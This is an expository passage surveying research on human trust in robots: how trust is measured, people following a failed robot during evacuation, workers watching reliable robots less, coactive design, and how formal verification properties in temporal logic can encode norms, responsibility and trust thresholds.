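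Trust ratings also depend on more than team performance. In Heron's pilot study, participants rated the robot that offered help unasked at 67 out of 100 on one trust scale and 77 on another. They rated the robot that mostly waited for questions at 39 and 59. Task accuracy was about the same, at 66% and 60%. These figures cover 24 people and exclude five sessions in which the robot could hardly understand the participant. Including those sessions reduced the estimated effect on trust by about half, and the true effect could have been zero.

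People's reported trust in automation is a poor predictor of how much they depend on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low.

Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Robots*, found no evidence of a link between people's trust in a pointing hand and their use of its pointing. In their experiment, 106 participants watched a hand on a screen point to one of two boxes, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked before an object appeared. For each extra point of trust in the hand, use of its pointing fell by 19 milliseconds, with a standard error of 44. This result does not rule out an effect of up to about 100 milliseconds in either direction. Participants also faced no penalty for looking at the wrong box, so the task hardly required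 trust in the sense of accepting a risk.

Bodily signals do better, at least for people whose data was used to fit the model. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, had 12 people supervise a simulated system that looked for troops in satellite data. Sensors recorded signals from their hearts, breathing, skin, brains and eyes, and the computer logged their clicks. The model explained 64% of the variation in trust ratings in trials not used to fit it, but its typical error was still about 60% of the error from always guessing the average. All the trials came from the same 12 people, and Rindfuss and colleagues leave testing on new participants to future work.

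Such a test may be hard to pass. *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* fits a separate model to each person's brain signals and does not claim that two people's ratings are comparable. If one nurse gives a 7 to the same level of trust that another gives a 5, a requirement such as "trust stays above 0.7" demands a different level of trust from each.

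Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, estimated trust from movement alone. A robot arm helped people pour chemicals, and a model used measures such as how long they watched the gripper, how far they moved away and how quickly they reacted. In 84% of cases, the model correctly predicted which of two robot movements a person preferred, but someone can prefer one movement while distrusting both. The signals are also ambiguous. Campagna and colleagues cite some research in which uneasy people move around more and other research in which they freeze.

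When a robot hands someone a cup, the most useful signal of trust may be the person's hand. In experiments in *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, people with low trust moved their hands more slowly and gripped harder. A robot can measure both, but a person also grips harder when the cup is wet. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out a similar ambiguity in people's decisions to rely on a machine.

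Part of the disagreement is about what trust is. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) report on three workshops that brought several disciplines together without aiming for a single definition. Psychologists distinguish trust based on someone's competence from trust based on an emotional bond, while computer scientists tend to treat trust as a variable to model and calibrate. Researchers cannot decide which of these a proof should be about by building better sensors.

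### Following a robot that has already failed

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes the best-known case of people relying on a robot they had reason to doubt. A robot guided each participant to a room. Then artificial smoke filled the building, a fire alarm went off, and the robot offered to show the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

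Merwin and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people's reliance on a robot can differ from their opinion of it, since participants could call the robot a bad guide and still follow it. The experiment is strong evidence of over-reliance but weaker evidence of overtrust, because participants may have assumed that a robot on duty in a fire was built for fires, or guessed that the fire wasn't real.

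Later work confirms that failures lower the trust people say they have in a robot. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on tasks modelled on a building site. Trust ratings dropped sharply when the robot failed. A sad face and an apology then restored 44% of the loss in a delivery task and 38% in an information-gathering task. Most of the recovery was in questions about interaction and communication, and ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partly. This is reasonable, since an apology shows that a robot can communicate but not that it can do the job.

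The evacuation exposes a gap in the PRTL* requirement against overtrust, which limits only how sure a person may be of a doubtful outcome. Someone who doubts the robot and follows it into a dark room doesn't violate it. It would be safer to write the requirement about the act:

G ¬(follows ∧ P ≤ 0.6 [ F safe ])

Anyone can see whether a person follows, so this formula needs no theory of trust. But the robot can't stop people from following it, so the engineer has to turn it into a rule for the robot:

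G (P ≤ 0.6 [ F safe ] → ¬offers_guidance)

A robot that is lost without knowing it will still break this rule.

### Why people watch a dependable robot less

Watching a robot takes time that a person could spend on something else. Suppose a robot drops one part in every 100 it delivers, and the penalty is 200 points for each part that hits the floor. A worker who watches can always catch the part, but gives up one point of their own work per delivery. The worker chooses to watch because doing so avoids an average penalty of two points per delivery.

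Engineers then improve the robot and prove that its new controller is correct. The gripper still slips once in 500 deliveries, which no proof about the controller can prevent. Watching the robot now saves only 0.4 points per delivery, so a sensible worker stops watching. As a result, one part in 500 hits the floor, whereas none did before the improvement.

Nobody has made a mistake here. The average cost per delivery has even fallen, from 1 point to 0.4. But suppose the safety case for the cell included the property

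G (slips → F≤1 caught)

Its proof assumed that the worker was watching. That was true when the engineers wrote it down, and their own success made it false.

There is some evidence that people look at automation less often when they have more trust in its performance. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) found this by combining three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*. They found no such link for trust in how the automation worked or in its purpose. The result is a correlation, and the participants were monitoring automation rather than working beside a verified robot.

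A modeller can make the chance that a person watches the robot depend on how often they have seen it fail, much as Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner makes it depend on trust. The check then has to use the rate of watching that people settle into after the robot improves, not the rate engineers observed before. Glances are easy to define and count, so the problem is a shortage of data. Researchers would have to follow the same workers for months, before and after a change in the robot's reliability, and ideally compare those who had heard about the proof with those who hadn't.

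It is simpler to make the cell safe even when nobody is watching, for example by putting a net under the gripper, than to assume how much attention people will pay.

### Coordinating without words

Two people carrying a table top through a door rarely discuss how to do it. When one slows down, the other feels the change and tilts their end. A model of all their unspoken beliefs about each other would be enormous, and nobody could check it against what they think.

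Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues offer a way around this in *Coactive Design* (2014). They argue that teamwork consists of managing interdependence. A designer should go through the job step by step and ask who can do each step, who needs help with it, and who could usefully give some. Some of this help is essential, as when the table top is too heavy for one. Some is optional, such as a warning about a loose floorboard. Either way, the partners need three qualities:

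- **Observable:** each can see what matters about the other's state and intentions.
- **Predictable:** each can anticipate the other well enough to plan around them.
- **Directable:** each can influence what the other does.

Part of the argument is that making robots more independent doesn't necessarily lead to teamwork. A robot strong enough to carry the table top alone is a worse partner if it turns without warning and can't be told to wait.

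Directability is the easiest of the three to check, because the robot's side depends only on its program:

G (told_to_wait → F≤1 stopped)

A checker can test observability by searching for two situations that look the same to the person but call for different actions. The robot arm's Guide and Standby modes were such a pair until the arm began to click when it changed mode. Passing this check proves that the information is available, but not that the person notices it.

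Formal verification can only approximate how predictable a robot is to people. One can prove that a robot always does the same thing in the same situation, but people will still find it surprising if its rule has 40 exceptions. Comparing the robot's plan with the one a person expects gives a closer approximation, but requires a model of that person's expectations.

Small physical details can also change whether a silent signal works. In Merwin and colleagues' experiment, a human hand, a humanoid hand and a three-fingered gripper pointed in the same directions and were right equally often. Before the object appeared, people looked at the indicated box for longer than the other one when the hand was human (496 against 338 milliseconds) or humanoid (359 against 209). With the gripper, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant (435 against 359). A formal model would probably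 represent all three gestures as a single "points" event, so a proof that relied on people following it might hold for a robot with a humanoid hand but not for one with a gripper.

### Norms, emotion and responsibility

Norms look easy to formalise, because many of them are already rules. The norm against interrupting, which Porfirio and colleagues' tool can check, might become

G (person_speaking → ¬robot_speaks)

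If a robot is formally required never to interrupt, it can't say "careful, that's hot" until the person has finished their sentence. The engineer can add an exception for danger, and then others for people who are talking to themselves or who have asked for a reminder. People don't need such a list because they know what the norm is for. The formula encodes the rule but not its purpose, so the robot will behave wrongly whenever it needs an exception that nobody thought of.

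Engineers usually represent emotion by the output of a detector. Heron's responsive robot detected an average of 3.5 "engaged" and 0.9 "frustrated" responses in a session of about 33 exchanges, and expressed empathy in 13% of them. A checker could verify that detected frustration always leads to encouragement. But the label omits the reason for the frustration, so the property would hold even if the robot's chatter was annoying someone and the encouragement added to it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' games can include guilt as a loss in a player's payoff, which helps predict choices but captures little about a person who feels guilty and starts avoiding their partner.

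To model responsibility, one can use Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge's collective commitments, which record who promised to do which step. One could also use the backwards search from controller synthesis to check whether a person had any move that would have prevented an accident. But this search doesn't test whether the person could reasonably have been expected to make that move. If the dressing robot hands control to a carer 0.4 seconds before the sleeve tears, the search may find that the carer could have prevented the tear, but few people would blame the carer.

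Naderi and colleagues cite a construction experiment in which workers who blamed themselves for a failure kept more trust in the robot than those who blamed the robot. The same failure can therefore affect trust differently depending on whom the worker blames, which the model doesn't include.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, would leave such judgements to people. In their example, a robot is watching a building when a civilian needs help to get away, and it should pass the choice between the two tasks to a human teammate. The team would agree before the mission when the robot has to do this and who is responsible for what it does. A verifier can then check

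G (dilemma_detected → X asks_teammate)

By design, the formula does not specify which choice is right. The arrangement works only if the robot can recognise a dilemma, which may require some of the moral understanding the arrangement was meant to avoid.

### Does a safety proof make people trust a robot?

Salehi Fathabadi, in *The Trust-Safety Divide* (2025), argues that verification researchers and trust researchers have each solved only part of the problem. Verification researchers prove that robots are safe, but hardly anyone outside their field can read the proofs. A railway operator who doesn't understand temporal logic may override a train controller that engineers have proved will never cause a collision, reducing both safety and efficiency. Trust researchers know what makes people accept a machine, but their methods lack the rigour that a surgical robot requires.

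The proposed remedy is "computational robot trust verification", in which a tool checks trust properties alongside safety properties and translates the proofs into evidence that ordinary users can understand. One sketch makes a robot's action trustworthy if it is

- explainable to a user with this level of expertise
- predictable in this task
- safe under these constraints.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Salehi Fathabadi cites surveys in which only 44% of people were comfortable with businesses using AI and 91% of organisations doubted that they were ready to use it safely. Neither figure is about robots or formal verification. Showing that proofs fail to produce trust would require comparing users who had been told about a proof with users who had not.

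The proposal also combines two aims. One is to prove that a robot's behaviour *justifies* trust, and the other is to prove that safety mechanisms *build* trust. The first is about the robot, and the sketch above is a reasonable start on it, although "explainable" and "predictable" still need definitions. The second is a claim about people, and only experiments can support it. The evacuees followed a robot that had done nothing to justify their trust, and the imagined railway operator overrides a system that warrants more trust.

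A person who understood a proof of a robot's behaviour might need to trust the robot less. Tielman and colleagues note that trust matters only under uncertainty, since someone who knows exactly what a partner will do can act on that knowledge. A nurse who knows that the robot always stops when she raises her hand doesn't need to trust it to stop, though she still needs to trust the engineers who told her that it does.

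### Aiming for enough trust

Webb and Hunt propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust high enough for the task at hand rather than assuming that more is always better. The level needed changes during a mission. When the team's trust doesn't match it, the team can build or repair trust, reduce trust in a robot that is no longer up to the job, or give a person more control so that the task requires less trust.

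Suppose a firefighter's trust in a robot is 0.6 on some scale. Searching an empty room may require 0.5 and moving an injured person 0.8. The robot can search by itself, but for the second task it should let the firefighter steer, which might require only 0.4. A checker could verify that the robot never starts a task without enough trust:

G (starts_task → trust ≥ required(task, autonomy))

This suits formal methods better than maximising trust does, because it gives the verifier a threshold to check and the robot something to do when trust falls short. It also removes the incentive to win people over with unnecessary apologies. However, the formula sets no upper limit on trust, so a robot that people trust at 0.99 always passes. To use Webb and Hunt's option of reducing trust, the designer needs to add an upper limit based on what the robot can do.

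The number 0.6 still has to be based on measurement. Webb and Hunt suggest a questionnaire before the mission and indirect signs during it, such as how closely the movements of people and robots synchronise. They warn that people interpret questionnaire wording differently, and that an improvised team may have no time for a survey and no eye trackers. The thresholds are therefore no more reliable than these measures, which often disagree.

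### What formal modellers can reply

A modeller can accept most of this evidence and still defend formal verification, most simply by arguing that a proof often doesn't need to model trust. A guarantee that constrains only the robot holds whether or not people trust it, although it can't show that the team will succeed.

Another reply is that a formal definition can be useful without being the only correct one. Tielman and colleagues describe one form of trust as the belief that a partner will keep to a particular contract. A verified property can serve as such a contract. An engineer can ask a nurse "Will it stop if you raise your hand?" instead of how much she trusts the robot, and compare her answer with the proof. If she says yes and the property holds, her trust is calibrated on that point. This approach leaves out benevolence and good faith, but engineers can ask the same question on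 every ward.

If the model must represent trust as a number, the modeller can run the check separately with values from ratings, behaviour and bodily signals. If the property holds with all three, any disagreement between the measures doesn't matter for this robot. If it holds with only one, the proof depends on an unsettled question about people, and the engineer should probably redesign the robot instead of choosing the most favourable measure.

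Formal treatment is hardest to defend when the formula leaves out what people care about. For example, a robot can satisfy every rule about interruptions and still be rude. A modeller can then only claim to have checked some necessary conditions for good manners, and leave the people who work with the robot to judge the rest.

### Findings that would change the classification

None of these behaviours has to stay where it is now. Evidence could make some of them easier to model and others harder.

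| Behaviour | Difficulty now | What would make it easier to model | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a dependable robot | Short of data | The same workers settle at a steady rate of glances that depends on the failures they have seen | The rate depends mainly on what colleagues say about the robot |
| Following a robot in an emergency | Short of data | Reliance in new buildings matches a model fitted in old ones | People behave differently once they believe the fire is real |
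| Responding to a silent signal | Approximate | One measurable feature of a hand or movement predicts who responds | Each new robot needs its own experiments |
| Trust in one stated promise | Approximate | People's answers predict when they will rely on that promise | People say they believe the promise but act as if they didn't |
| Trust in general | No agreed definition | Ratings, behaviour and bodily signals predict one another in people the model has never seen | |
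| Responsibility | No agreed definition | People from different professions blame the same teammate in the same cases | |

The test for trust in general is feasible, because studies like that of Rindfuss and colleagues already collect all three kinds of measure. Such studies would need more participants and a model that predicts the trust of people it has no earlier data on. If the test succeeded, researchers could still disagree about what trust is, but a verifier would have a quantity to work with. Agreement about whom to blame would not establish responsibility, because everyone could blame the same teammate and be wrong.
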